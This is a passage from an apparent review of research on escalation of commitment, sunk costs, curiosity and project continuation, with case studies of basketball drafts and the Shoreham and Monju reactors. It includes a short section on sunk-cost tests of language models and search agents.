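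Arkes and Blumer also found that people who had imagined an earlier investment in a project gave a higher estimate of its chance of success than people who had not. A scientist in this position may break the forward-looking rule while believing that she is following it, because the money already spent has raised her estimate. Students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the sunk-cost effect, so knowing the rule may not be much protection.

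Responsibility seems to matter less in these studies than in Staw's. Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect. In Olivola's 2018 experiments, as described by Białek and colleagues, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. The eaters had no decision of their own to defend, which fits Arkes and Blumer's theory that people dislike waste.

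The sunk cost effect is less dependable when real money is involved. Białek and colleagues report that Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found the effect when participants answered the usual imaginary scenarios, but when the same participants made actual decisions, higher past costs made them less likely to continue. Friedman and colleagues had trouble producing the effect consistently in 2007, but Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell reproduced it in 2021.

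In a 2015 meta-analysis, Roth and colleagues distinguish decisions about using something one has paid for, as with the theater tickets, from decisions about spending more to reach a goal, as with the plane. Continuing a hazardous project is a decision of the second kind. There is plenty of evidence that people count sunk costs in such decisions, but most of it comes from experiments with imaginary scenarios.

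Some examples from outside the laboratory also seem to fit the sunk cost effect. In penny auctions, every bidder has to pay their last bid but only the highest bidder gets the product, and bidders often continue because of what they have already committed. Doctors sometimes continue a treatment that isn't working for one patient when they wouldn't start it for another with identical symptoms. But doctors may also continue because stopping, unlike never starting, means explaining the decision to a patient who expects the treatment.

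### Sunk costs, harm and trust

In most of these experiments, only the decision-maker or her company can lose. Meyers and colleagues studied harm to others in *Wronging Past Rights* (2019), which reports preregistered experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants considered immoral actions that had become futile, where continuing would cause further harm for no obvious benefit. They were more willing to continue if they had already sunk costs into the action. In a separate experiment, past investment made the action seem more morally acceptable.

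This finding is especially relevant to hazardous projects. If a team counts the 80 it has already spent in the worked example, its arithmetic is wrong, but it may still judge the harm to others clearly. If past investment also makes harm seem more acceptable, the team will give too little weight to H, the expected harm to outsiders. Reminding the team to consider safety would then help less, because what it had spent would already have influenced its judgment of safety. Meyers's participants were judging short stories, so it is unknown how strongly this happens among people doing real work.

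Other people's reactions may make it harder to abandon a failing course of action. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison and colleagues report experiments with 3,888 people in which participants entrusted 29% more money to those who persisted with a failing course of action than to those who stopped. The trust had some basis, as people who persisted also proved more trustworthy.

So people may continue a project for their reputation and be right that it helps. In Chulkov and Barron's model, executives continue bad projects to hide an error, but Dorison's experiments suggest that persistence can earn trust even when everyone can see that the project is failing. A scientist who leaves a dangerous project might lose her colleagues' trust, even if they agree with her reasons. The people the project endangers might admire her for leaving, but they don't usually decide whether she gets her next job.

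### Escalation in language models

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's language model o4-mini. After bad results, the model put only $4.65 million of the $20 million into a division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million into one chosen by a predecessor, so responsibility slightly reduced its commitment. When two instances of the model discussed the decision as equals, they backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one instance decided and the other only advised. These figures need caution, because the paper gives average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for the two groups, which cannot produce its overall average of 0.487. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, had stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition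 to pay. It gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The researchers compared this only with an even split, so it isn't clear which pressure mattered, and the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division regardless of past spending.

Language models may avoid the sunk cost error partly because their training data include textbook descriptions of it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to test this by changing the stories and by varying whether the prompt named the psychological effect under study. He tested gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, in 12 combinations of conditions. The sunk cost effect was at or near zero in all of them, compared with an assumed human effect of about 35 percentage points in how often people continue. The same model did imitate other human biases when prompted. It went along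 with a group's obviously wrong answer in 83% of trials when the prompt mentioned the famous conformity experiment, and in none when it did not.

Story problems may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the middle of a long task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models search a small collection of documents about fictional people and events, in which one trail led to the answer and another led nowhere. They inserted ten fruitless searches along the wrong trail into the record of the model's work, told it to continue, and checked whether its searches moved to the right trail. For comparison, they inserted ten equally long searches about unrelated topics.

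Eight of the nine models tested changed direction less often after the dead end than after unrelated searches. The drop was 15 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was far larger for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which found the right trail in 87% of trials after unrelated searches but in only 23.5% after the dead end. The ninth, MiniMax M2.5, showed no drop.

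This is probably not a sunk cost effect. Xiao and Yu also told models either that the earlier work was their own or that another assistant had done it, and found no detectable difference, which is evidence against self-justification. Unlike the unrelated searches, the dead-end record contained names and leads that could suggest what to search for next. A model could therefore stay on the wrong trail by following those leads, without considering the effort behind them. A person might do the same after reading a colleague's notes. Whatever the cause, users should expect these systems to be slower to abandon a bad approach that is already in their record.

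### From students to scientists

At Los Alamos, people with more invested in the bomb also knew more about it, had different jobs and had often joined for different reasons. Historians therefore cannot isolate the effect of investment as cleanly as an experiment can by randomly varying the price of theater tickets.

When a scientist stays on a project, these experiments give a reason to consider her past investment as an explanation, but they don't show that it was the explanation. In the plane scenario, 85% of people continued when they had a past investment, and 17% would have spent the money without one. If that 17% would also have continued, then 68 of every 85 people who continued, or four in five, did so because of the project's history. At the theater, full-price buyers attended about 0.8 more plays than the others, out of 4.1, so only about a fifth of their attendance came from the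 price.

The investments in the experiments are also tiny compared with a career. Staw's students became responsible for a division by reading a few pages and writing a short justification. A weapons physicist may have spent five years on a design, moved her family for it and learned skills that are useful for little else. The pull to continue may be much stronger for her, but the theater result shows that it can also fade, and over the years she has more chances to reconsider her decision than a student who makes one in ten minutes.

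Experimenters also cannot easily reproduce the way people join hazardous projects. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by removing differences in preference. But scientists usually work on problems they find important or interesting, so preference is a large part of why they stay. Liking their opening cards made the poker players more likely to continue, even after allowing for responsibility.

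Some researchers have studied people other than undergraduates. In one experiment, 285 businesspeople from executive MBA programs made decisions about a hypothetical new product at three stages of its development, all given the same news about its performance. Their commitment was generally higher when they were personally responsible for the product, and also when the product was more innovative. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested advice from the student experiments in a functioning organization. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. These results make it less likely that responsibility affects only students, although neither study involved a project that endangered anyone.

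The most serious gap concerns projects that are going well. In Staw's experiment, the students who chose a division and saw it succeed most resemble the scientists at Los Alamos, and they gave it no more than about half of the money. Judging by them, responsibility would not have kept anyone on the bomb project. The poker experiments suggest the opposite, because players who had made the first bet were also more likely to continue with good cards. But in both cases, good news meant that the goal was still worth reaching. Meyers's experiments come closer to Los Alamos, because participants decided whether to continue something harmful after it had lost its purpose. But continuing was plainly futile, whereas a working weapon can always be put to another use.

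## Studies of curiosity, completion and attachment to an invention

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether a "technically sweet" problem makes people do something they would otherwise refuse to do. But Oppenheimer's remark covers several motives that researchers have studied separately. A physicist with a promising design may want to finish it because it is nearly done. She may be curious to see whether it works, or attached to it because it is new and hers. She may also be so absorbed in the engineering that she gives little thought to the people the device could hurt.

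### Nearness to the finish

Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-evading plane varied spending and progress together, because the company that had spent most of its money also had a nearly complete plane. Some other early experiments on sunk costs did the same, so their results may be completion effects rather than sunk-cost effects.

Conlon and Garland (1993) varied money spent and progress separately. For example, a $10 million research project could be described in four versions, with either $1 million or $9 million spent and the work either 10% or 90% complete. If past spending matters, people should be keener to continue after $9 million at either level of progress, and if being close to finishing matters, they should be keener at 90% at either level of spending. Conlon and Garland found that progress, not money, seemed to drive the decision to continue.

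In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), Garland and Conlon extended the work to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Progress again strongly affected whether people intended to invest, and the usual sunk cost effect did not appear. *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) cites a third paper with the same pattern, by Boehne and Paese (2000). It also notes that in one of Garland and Conlon's studies, people became less willing to continue as the amount spent rose.

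This makes it likely that much of the difference in the plane story came from the wish to finish, but it doesn't rule out the sunk cost effect. Everyone in the Ohio theater experiment had the same number of plays left to see, so nearness to the end cannot explain why the people who paid full price went more often.

The wish to finish can also be sensible, because a project that is nearly complete usually costs less to finish. A story therefore shows a bias only if it holds the cost of finishing constant. The reversed effect of spending can also be explained without bias. If two projects are half finished and one has cost nine times as much, the expensive one has probably gone badly, and its second half may be expensive too.

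Experts sometimes give evidence more weight than sunk costs when making decisions in their own field. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked petroleum geologists about a site where a company had already drilled some dry wells. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another. Each dry well added to the sunk cost, but it was also evidence that there was no oil.

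Experienced managers also show the completion effect. Chang and Ho (2004), in *Judgment and Decision Making in Project Continuation*, compared 222 managers who had planned and evaluated projects with 146 business students. The managers had a strong tendency to continue, especially when the project was closer to completion.

People's priorities also seem to change during a project. In a laboratory study reported in *Decision-making and behavior fluidity* (2004), participants rated finishing the task as more and more important as the end approached, and economic aims such as staying within budget as less and less important, although they had no new information about why the task mattered. This resembles the goal shift described in the theory section, in which people keep pursuing a target after it stops serving the purpose they chose it for.

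The same paper reports that participants put the fewest additional resources into safety in the middle of a project, and more at the beginning and end. In records from the road construction industry, accidents among workers also peaked near the midpoint. So getting close to the finish doesn't necessarily make people careless. But the study covered only the safety of workers, who face the danger while the project is under way, and didn't measure concern for people whom the finished product might hurt.

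Managers may also keep quiet about problems when a project is nearly finished. *The Consequences of Completion* (2011) reports three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, that linked being close to completion with further investment and a tendency to conceal negative information. This would make outside control weakest when a dangerous device is almost ready, because the sponsor often relies on the project's managers for news.

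### Curiosity about unpleasant things

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that curiosity can override good sense. Hsee and Ruan told 54 students that they could pass the time before an experiment by clicking pens left over from another one. For one group, red stickers marked the five pens that would give an electric shock and green stickers marked the five that wouldn't. For the other group, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some had batteries and some didn't.

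According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average, while students who knew what would happen clicked about three, one green and two red. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* gives a mundane possible explanation. A student who only wants to try one pen of each kind needs just two clicks when the stickers show which is which, but usually needs more when they don't.

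Hsee and Ruan therefore gave every student in a second study ten pens of each color. Anyone who wanted to sample both kinds could click one red and one green. The students clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the others. If they had just been bored, they could have clicked the green pens without any risk.

The researchers then replaced the pens with 48 buttons on a screen. Some buttons were labeled as playing the sound of nails on a chalkboard, some were labeled as playing running water, and others had a question mark and could play either. People who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for people who saw mostly labeled ones. The people who clicked more felt worse afterward.

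Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the pen experiment, but other laboratories have found that people will make sacrifices for information they can't use. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 40 people watch a series of coin flips that decided how much money they would win. The winnings went into their account either way, but to learn the amount they had to accept a burst of painful heat on the forearm. They accepted less often as the pain increased, but still accepted the highest level, averaging almost 46°C, in nearly half of the trials.

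FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, used a game in which players inflated an on-screen balloon for points and lost the points if it burst. After a win, players could find out how much further they could have gone. The limit was random each time, so knowing it was almost useless, and players who asked nearly always learned that they could have won more. They still asked after 46% of wins and felt worse for it, and they tended to take bigger risks on the next balloon when they felt worse. The researchers confirmed the main findings in a preregistered experiment with 361 people.

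In the balloon game, players asked for the information 67% of the time when it was free, but only 18% of the time when it cost them points that were worth money. The information did attract them, but not very strongly once they had to pay for it themselves. A scientist on a hazardous project usually doesn't spend her own money to satisfy her curiosity, so her position is closer to that of the players who got the information free.

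Other results are more mixed. *Curiosity or savouring?* reports that curiosity about a lottery's outcome increased with uncertainty, as Hsee and Ruan would predict, but that people were more curious about possible gains than possible losses. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people sitting alone with their thoughts could give themselves shocks of several known strengths or one of random strength. They showed no clear preference for the random one. However, most tried every type, and many said afterward that they had been curious, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a special attraction to uncertainty than against curiosity in general.

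People also tend to underestimate their own curiosity. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, ran five experiments with 243 people in all. Participants played a card game in which they could give up points to see a card a few seconds early, though seeing it early didn't change what they won. Before each block of rounds, they predicted how often they would look, or in one experiment how often someone like them would. Their predictions were generally too low, although the difference was not statistically reliable in one experiment. A physicist who plans to stop at a test and then decide whether to build the design may similarly underestimate how much she will want to see the next result.

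Hsee and Ruan found a way to weaken the effect. In an online study where people could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, those who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked fewer pictures and ended up happier. But this worked by making people think about their own feelings, so it might not deter a scientist who expected to be delighted by a successful test.

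In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016), Hsee asks whether scientists might study how to alter the human genome or build new weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity, without paying enough attention to the risks. His experiments don't answer this question. The students in them risked a shock of about 60 volts to themselves, could not satisfy their curiosity by hurting anyone else, and had reason to trust that a university would not seriously injure them.

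Curiosity about an uncertain outcome also differs from what Oppenheimer described. Hsee and Ruan's students wanted to click the yellow pens because they didn't know what would happen, and passed over the ones they could predict. Oppenheimer was explaining why attitudes changed when a design appeared that was clearly likely to work. If curiosity were the whole explanation, interest in the hydrogen bomb should have been greatest while nobody knew how to build one. A good design could plausibly raise a narrower and more tempting question, since a team can test a specific device but not a vague idea. The pen experiment doesn't show whether this is true, because the pens were equally easy to click whether or not the students knew the outcome.

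### Attachment to new products and inventions

In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), Schmidt and Calantone suggested that the excitement a really new product creates inside a company makes managers reluctant to stop it, even when the evidence is clearly against it. They asked business managers to imagine developing a sensor for car airbags, described to some as an innovative product and to others as a small improvement on existing ones. The managers decided at each of three stages whether to keep investing, and those with the innovative sensor chose to continue significantly more often. The result about 285 businesspeople in the previous section comes from the same line of research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

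This is probably the closest experimental analogue of technical sweetness, because the managers responded to a quality of the product and had no history with it. But excitement is only one explanation. Forecasts for a new kind of product are usually less reliable than forecasts for a minor improvement, so a manager can reasonably give less weight to bad news about a new product. An innovative product might also open up a larger market or teach the company something useful for later products. Managers who reasoned this way would continue more often without being attached to the product. The airbag sensor was also meant to save lives, so the managers did not have to weigh its novelty against any harm.

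Many inventors carry on after discouraging advice. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed independent inventors who had sent their ideas to a Canadian program that assessed inventions for a fee. Of those advised to stop, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. The program's advice predicted commercial failure well, so most of those who kept spending money were unlikely to get it back. Inventors who were more optimistic, or who had already spent more, were more likely to keep spending.

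This evidence is valuable because it involves real inventions and real money, but it is hard to interpret because past spending was not randomly assigned. An inventor's belief in her idea could explain both her past and her future spending. The higher figure for time than for money suggests that many inventors may also have continued because they enjoyed the work, in which case the time was well spent.

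People also persist more with goals they chose themselves. In two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), summarized in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), escalation was strongest when people had set their own goal, weaker when somebody had assigned it, and weakest when they had inherited it. Responsibility for the decision did not explain the differences. The same paper summarizes four experiments by Weeth and colleagues (2020), in which people were more likely to escalate when their outlook matched the project. People oriented toward research and development, for example, were more likely to escalate on exploratory projects. Laboratories create this match on purpose by hiring people who find the work interesting.

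Nickel and colleagues studied how managers' past mistakes affect later projects. Their two experiments, with 302 innovation managers in total, distinguished persisting with a project that failed from dropping one that would have succeeded. Managers who had persisted with a failed project expected to regret continuing with the next doubtful one. This made them less likely to continue, unless they were strongly focused on duty and avoiding losses. Managers who had dropped a good project expected to regret stopping again, which made them more likely to continue if they were strongly focused on gains and ideals.

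If the same holds in science, a laboratory's history could matter as much as its current project. A group that once abandoned an idea and watched a rival succeed with it would be harder to stop the next time. But the managers were considering failing products, and the study did not examine how they would react to a product that worked but was no longer needed.

Hoelzl and Loewenstein studied the fear of a rival more directly. They ran a laboratory experiment with pairs of people, in which the first player paid 10 cents per draw to take marbles from a cage. One marble was red and worth $7. After 20 practice draws without a win, 80 marbles remained and the first player could make up to 50 more draws. In some pairs, the second player could take over where the first one stopped.

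The next draw was worth only 8.75 cents (7/80 of a dollar), less than its price. But the player didn't put losing marbles back, so each losing draw improved the odds. The last draw, with 31 marbles left, was worth about 23 cents. A player who planned to keep drawing until she won or reached the limit would come out about 91 cents ahead on average. As in the search for the lost ring, the earlier attempts were a good reason to continue.

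First players kept going longer when someone else could take over, or when they knew they would find out what would have happened if they had continued. Neither condition changed the odds, the prize or the price of a draw. Hoelzl and Loewenstein suggest that people may expect to feel more regret, more self-blame or some envy if another person wins with their abandoned investment. In this game, such feelings pushed people toward continuing, which was the better choice.

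A scientist who drops a dangerous project is in a similar position, because a rival may finish it and everyone will hear about it. She may say that someone else will build the device anyway. This can be a sound argument, since stopping prevents little of the harm if a rival will certainly build the same device. But she might also say it because she can't bear the rival finishing first, and the marble game shows that this feeling can influence people even when it has no bearing on the result. The argument is more trustworthy when it comes from someone who would be equally happy for the rival to get the credit.

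### Keeping the ethical side out of view

An engineer might also build something harmful because she sees only an engineering problem. Research on ethical framing addresses this possibility, though mostly in business settings. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to play managers in an industry whose members had agreed to reduce their pollution. Some were told that breaking the agreement carried a small chance of inspection and a small fine. They cooperated less than those who faced no penalty, and were more likely to describe the choice as a business decision and less likely to call it an ethical one. The fine apparently encouraged them to work out whether cheating would be profitable.

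In Kern and Chugh (2009), people imagined trying to buy a competing company and read that they had either a 25% chance of gaining it or a 75% chance of losing it. The odds were the same, but people who read about losing were more willing to use improperly obtained inside information. In another experiment, the effect appeared when people had to decide quickly but not when they had time. This could matter for projects with deadlines, where people talk about falling behind.

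Later studies of losses and dishonesty have had mixed results. Schindler and Pfattheicher (2017) found that people lied more in games of chance to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Charness and colleagues (2019) found no such difference in a die-rolling game when they paid people in the usual way, with money in an envelope at the end. Both studies tested a similar idea but did not repeat Kern and Chugh's stories, so they leave the original result uncertain without overturning it.

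Few researchers have studied project continuation decisions that involve an ethical question. *The roles of self‐interest and ethical reasoning in project continuance decisions* describes a study of 58 executive MBA students from China, who had to decide whether to continue an unprofitable project. On the whole they leaned toward continuing, though less than American and Taiwanese participants had in earlier studies. Even an entirely selfish decision would have cost the company money without putting anyone at risk.

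None of these experiments presented the same choice as an engineering problem to one group and an ethical problem to another. The pollution study comes closest, but it varied a fine instead. Engineers may well concentrate on technical questions at work, but that alone doesn't show that they ignore the consequences. Many engineers, such as airbag designers, think about harm as part of their job.

Studies show that people like to finish things, will put up with some pain to satisfy their curiosity, and are patient with new products. Oppenheimer's claim also requires that the elegance of a solution can by itself lead experts to overlook or accept a serious danger to other people. No experiment has tested this link, the one that matters most for hazardous projects.

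An experiment could test this step with working engineers. Each would read about a device that could do serious harm. The design would be ingenious in one version and clumsy in the other, but the cost, the chance of working and the danger would be the same. The description would have to state the chance of working, because elegant designs often work better and an engineer could reasonably prefer one for that reason. The researchers would ask each engineer whether to build the device and how much harm they expected from it.

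If the elegant version made the engineers more willing to build without changing their estimates of harm, they would be counting their own pleasure in the work as a reason to build, like the scientist in the worked example. Someone who doesn't share that pleasure could correct for it by making the decision herself from the engineers' estimates. If elegance also lowered those estimates, they would be wrong, and she would need an assessment from people who had never found the design attractive.

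## Records and case studies of organizations that carried on too long

In an experiment, researchers can change only a project's history and keep its prospects the same, but they can't do this with a real organization such as a power company. To study real decisions, they therefore look for organizations with good records of what they spent and what they got for it. Professional basketball teams have among the best, because statisticians record what each player does in every game.

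### Expensive basketball players

Each year the teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in a draft, and the weakest teams generally choose early. A team that chooses early passes up more players and pays a higher salary. Once it has the player, though, these are sunk costs, and the coach should use whoever helps the team most.

In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) tested whether coaches gave more playing time to players drafted earlier, even when they performed no better. They studied players from the 1980 to 1986 drafts, comparing those with similar records of scoring, "toughness" (mainly rebounds and blocked shots) and "quickness" (assists and steals), and allowing for injuries, trades and the team's results. In his second season, a player got about 23 more minutes for each place earlier he was drafted. The first choice therefore played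 around 638 minutes more than the 29th that season, or nearly eight minutes a game. In the fifth season, each place still brought about 14 more minutes. Teams also kept their early choices longer and traded them less often.

Coaches might have had good reasons for this. An early draft pick may have talent that his statistics don't show yet, or he may sell tickets. Staw and Hoang replied that fans soon lose interest in a disappointing player, and that in the fourth and fifth seasons draft position still predicted playing time but no longer predicted performance.

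Camerer and Weber (1998), who doubted the result, tested other explanations for it in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, using data on 229 players from the drafts of 1986 to 1991. They reasoned that weak teams choose early and have poor substitutes, so an early choice might play a lot because his team had nobody better. They therefore controlled for the quality of the substitutes. To account for what teams could have known about a player's talent, they also included an outside expert's ranking of players from before the draft. These controls did not weaken the effect, although it faded sooner than in the original study.

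Camerer and Weber then separated the information in a player's draft position from the cost it represents. They predicted each player's performance in a given season from his past performance, his draft position and everything else they had measured, then tested whether draft position still predicted his playing time after accounting for this expected performance. It did, but the effect was only about half as large as before. Each earlier place in the draft was worth about 14 more minutes over the second season and 2 more over the fifth, and the effect was statistically reliable only in the second and third seasons. The gap in playing time between the first and the 29th choice shrank to less than five minutes a game.

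Even this remaining effect may not come from sunk costs. Camerer and Weber point out that the team that drafts a player is often the one that overrates him most, so it may use him too much until it learns better. They also reasoned that if teams were defending their own draft choices, the effect should disappear once a player is traded, but they found no reliable sign that it did.

Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, found no sunk-cost effect on playing time. They used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. The last player chosen in the first round of the NBA draft is usually about as good as the first player chosen in the second. But under the rules from 1995 onward, the first-round player had a three-year guaranteed contract, and the second-round player usually had a shorter and cheaper one, often with no guarantee.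 If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop suddenly between the two. Among 409 players drafted from 1995 to 2005, it did not, and the few reliable differences went the other way.

This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones, but its estimates are imprecise because few players are close to the cutoff. In players' second season, the results are compatible with anything from about five fewer minutes a game for first-round players to about six more. The second-round players who win a place on a team and play regularly are also a select group, and may be better than their statistics suggest.

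More recent studies use pay instead of draft position. According to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019), Alexander Hinton and Yiguo Sun studied 465 players over four seasons and found that higher-paid players got 42 to 48 seconds more per game than equally good players on less than half their salary. Keefer's *Sunk costs in the NBA* (2021) used a sudden increase in pay in the 2016–17 season, when new television contracts let teams spend far more and players who signed that year earned about 82% more on average as a result. The extra money brought them 1.93 more minutes a game, about as much as a large improvement in their play would have. Because the increase had nothing to do with ability, this is the most convincing of the basketball studies, although teams may have used the money to outbid each other for players they already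 planned to use a lot.

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* (Keefer, 2017) reports a similar result in American football. It also compares players chosen just before and just after the end of the first round. The first-round players earned more but were no more productive, and a 10% higher cost to the team was associated with 2.7 more games in the starting lineup.

Most of these studies find that teams favor players who cost them more, but the effect is much smaller than in the story of the radar-evading plane. In basketball it amounts to at most a few minutes of playing time in a 48-minute game. Hinton argues that if the bias exists in a business with so much data, it probably also affects businesses where information about performance is slower and less accurate. That is plausible, and Camerer and Weber were surprised to find the bias in basketball, where owners watch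 closely and coaches see results every few days. But nobody has shown how much it grows when feedback is poor, as it is for a reactor that takes 20 years to build.

Other studies of real decisions are harder to interpret. Camerer and Weber describe one in which entrepreneurs who had started their businesses invested more than those who had bought theirs, and another in which supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. Both findings fit escalation, but they also fit a simpler explanation: people start businesses and hire employees because they think highly of those businesses and employees, and they are slow to change their minds.

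### The Shoreham nuclear plant

A project that goes far over its budget is not necessarily a case of escalation. Camerer and Weber use the film *Titanic* as an illustration. Suppose a studio expects a film to cost $150 million and earn $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish. It should continue, because it will pay $85 million to get $200 million. The studio loses money overall, but its mistake was underestimating the cost at the start.

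The same reasoning can go wrong if the cost estimates are repeatedly too low. Imagine a plant that will be worth $1 billion when complete. Every year the engineers report that another $400 million will finish it, and every year the directors approve the money, since $1 billion is more than $400 million. After five years they have spent $2 billion. They ignored sunk costs each time, but they failed to learn that the engineers' estimates are unreliable.

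In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company, a private utility, announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York State. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) gives the original estimate as $75 million, while the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body, gives it as $65 million. The company switched to a larger reactor in the late 1960s. By the late 1970s the expected cost was about $2 billion, and by 1989 the cost was over $5 billion. The company finished the plant and tested it at low power, but in 1989 it agreed with the state to abandon the plant, which never supplied any electricity.

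The danger to its neighbors, rather than its cost, stopped Shoreham. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in a plan. The company wrote one without the county.

Clarke and Perrow use Shoreham to argue that organizations write such plans partly to justify risky systems to themselves and others. The plans are often wildly unrealistic because they rest on little or no experience. In terms of the forward-looking rule, such a plan makes the expected harm to outsiders look small without reducing it. It also replaces a question about safety with a task the company can complete, and managers may then feel they have dealt with the danger.

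Ross and Staw use the case to support a "temporal model," in which the causes of persistence change as a project ages. Gely's law article *Of Sinking and Escalating* (1998) sorts these causes into four groups. Project causes include expected profit. Psychological causes include the wish to justify an earlier choice, and social causes include the fear of losing face in front of colleagues and rivals. Structural causes come from how the organization works and from its ties to others, such as contracts, departments that depend on the project, and political allies.

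Economics was enough to explain why a utility would want a reactor like Shoreham in 1966, when nuclear power looked cheap and demand for electricity was growing quickly. Later, as the cost rose and opposition grew, the company's leaders had a public commitment to defend. This middle stage is the hardest to document, because executives seldom write down that they are afraid of looking foolish.

The structural causes are easier to see. American regulators commonly let a utility charge its customers for a new plant only once the plant was in use. Until then, the company carried much of the cost itself, with borrowed money. Abandoning Shoreham could therefore have ruined the company, while opening the plant would have let it recover billions of dollars. The past spending was a sunk cost for the people of Long Island, who would pay either way, but not for the company, because getting the money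 back depended on what it did next. The company gave up the plant only when the state agreed to let it raise its prices.

### The Monju reactor

Japan has almost no oil or uranium of its own. In the 1950s and 1960s its planners expected nuclear power to grow so fast around the world that uranium would become scarce. A fast breeder reactor seemed to solve the problem, because it can make more plutonium fuel than it uses. Japan began building Monju, a prototype breeder in the coastal city of Tsuruga, in 1985. It sustained its first chain reaction in April 1994 and began sending electricity to the grid in August 1995.

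The fear of a uranium shortage had largely passed by then. Nuclear power had grown more slowly than planners expected, mining companies had found more uranium, and the price was low. The United States had canceled its prototype breeder in 1983, Germany had abandoned a finished one in 1991, and Britain had closed its last one in 1994.

In December 1995, hundreds of kilograms of the liquid sodium that cooled the Monju reactor leaked from a pipe and caught fire. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, which makes sodium-cooled reactors difficult to run. The leak hurt nobody and released no radioactivity, but the operator lost the public's trust by hiding video of the damage. Monju stayed shut for more than 14 years. It restarted in May 2010, but that August a fuel-handling machine weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel, and Monju never ran again. In 2012 the operator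 admitted that it had failed to inspect thousands of components on time, and the next year regulators barred it from preparing to restart the reactor.

Japan's government decided in December 2016 to dismantle the Monju reactor, which had run for about 250 days in 22 years and had cost more than a trillion yen (roughly $9 billion). Officials estimated that restarting it would take eight years and at least another 540 billion yen, while dismantling it would cost about 375 billion yen over 30 years. Japan would have had to dismantle the reactor eventually, so the cost of doing so was not a reason to keep going.

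Officials gave different reasons for Japan's Monju breeder reactor over the years. They first cited the scarcity of uranium. When uranium turned out to be cheap, they emphasized energy independence and a complete "fuel cycle," in which Japan would extract plutonium from its used fuel and burn it in breeders. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and needed much less nuclear fuel. The government's 2014 energy plan then presented Monju as a research center for reducing the volume and toxicity of nuclear waste.

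The later reasons had some basis, since Japan has a lot of nuclear waste and fast reactors might help with it. But this was the same reactor under three successive justifications, and the last came when it had been idle for most of two decades. Someone looking for a way to deal with the waste in 2014 would hardly have chosen a damaged prototype from the 1980s whose operator had missed thousands of inspections.

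Other commitments better explain why Monju survived. Jobs and government subsidies in the surrounding prefecture depended on the reactor, and the large manufacturers that had built it hoped to build its successors. Aomori Prefecture, in the far north, had agreed to store used fuel on the understanding that Japan would reprocess it, and could demand its removal if the government dropped that plan. Closing Monju would also have raised the awkward question of what the country's plutonium was for. When the government finally closed the reactor, it kept its policy of developing fast reactors, so it did not have to answer that question.

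### How the causes change

Shoreham and Monju suggest that a project can continue at first for personal reasons and later for institutional ones. Most of the people who chose to build Monju had left their posts long before 2014, so self-justification in the strict sense explains little about its last years. An official who inherited the project had no initial decision of his own to defend, but if he canceled it he would have to deal with a governor, several companies and his own ministry.

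This affects how one should judge the people involved, because structural causes are often real future costs. In the worked example, finishing costs 20 and the result is worth 10, so continuing loses 10. Suppose the organization has also signed a contract that makes it pay a supplier 15 if it cancels. Stopping then loses 15, so the organization does better by continuing, and a manager who argues this is not making the sunk cost error. But the 15 only moves from the organization to the supplier, so finishing still loses 10 for everyone combined, plus any harm to outsiders if the product is dangerous.

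Leaders can also add to the cost of stopping, deliberately or without thinking about it. Long contracts secure supplies and lower prices, so builders of power plants sign them, as AI companies now do for data centers. Each contract makes it more expensive to stop later. An organization that wants to stay free to stop has to pay for that freedom early, when the project still looks good and stopping seems unlikely.

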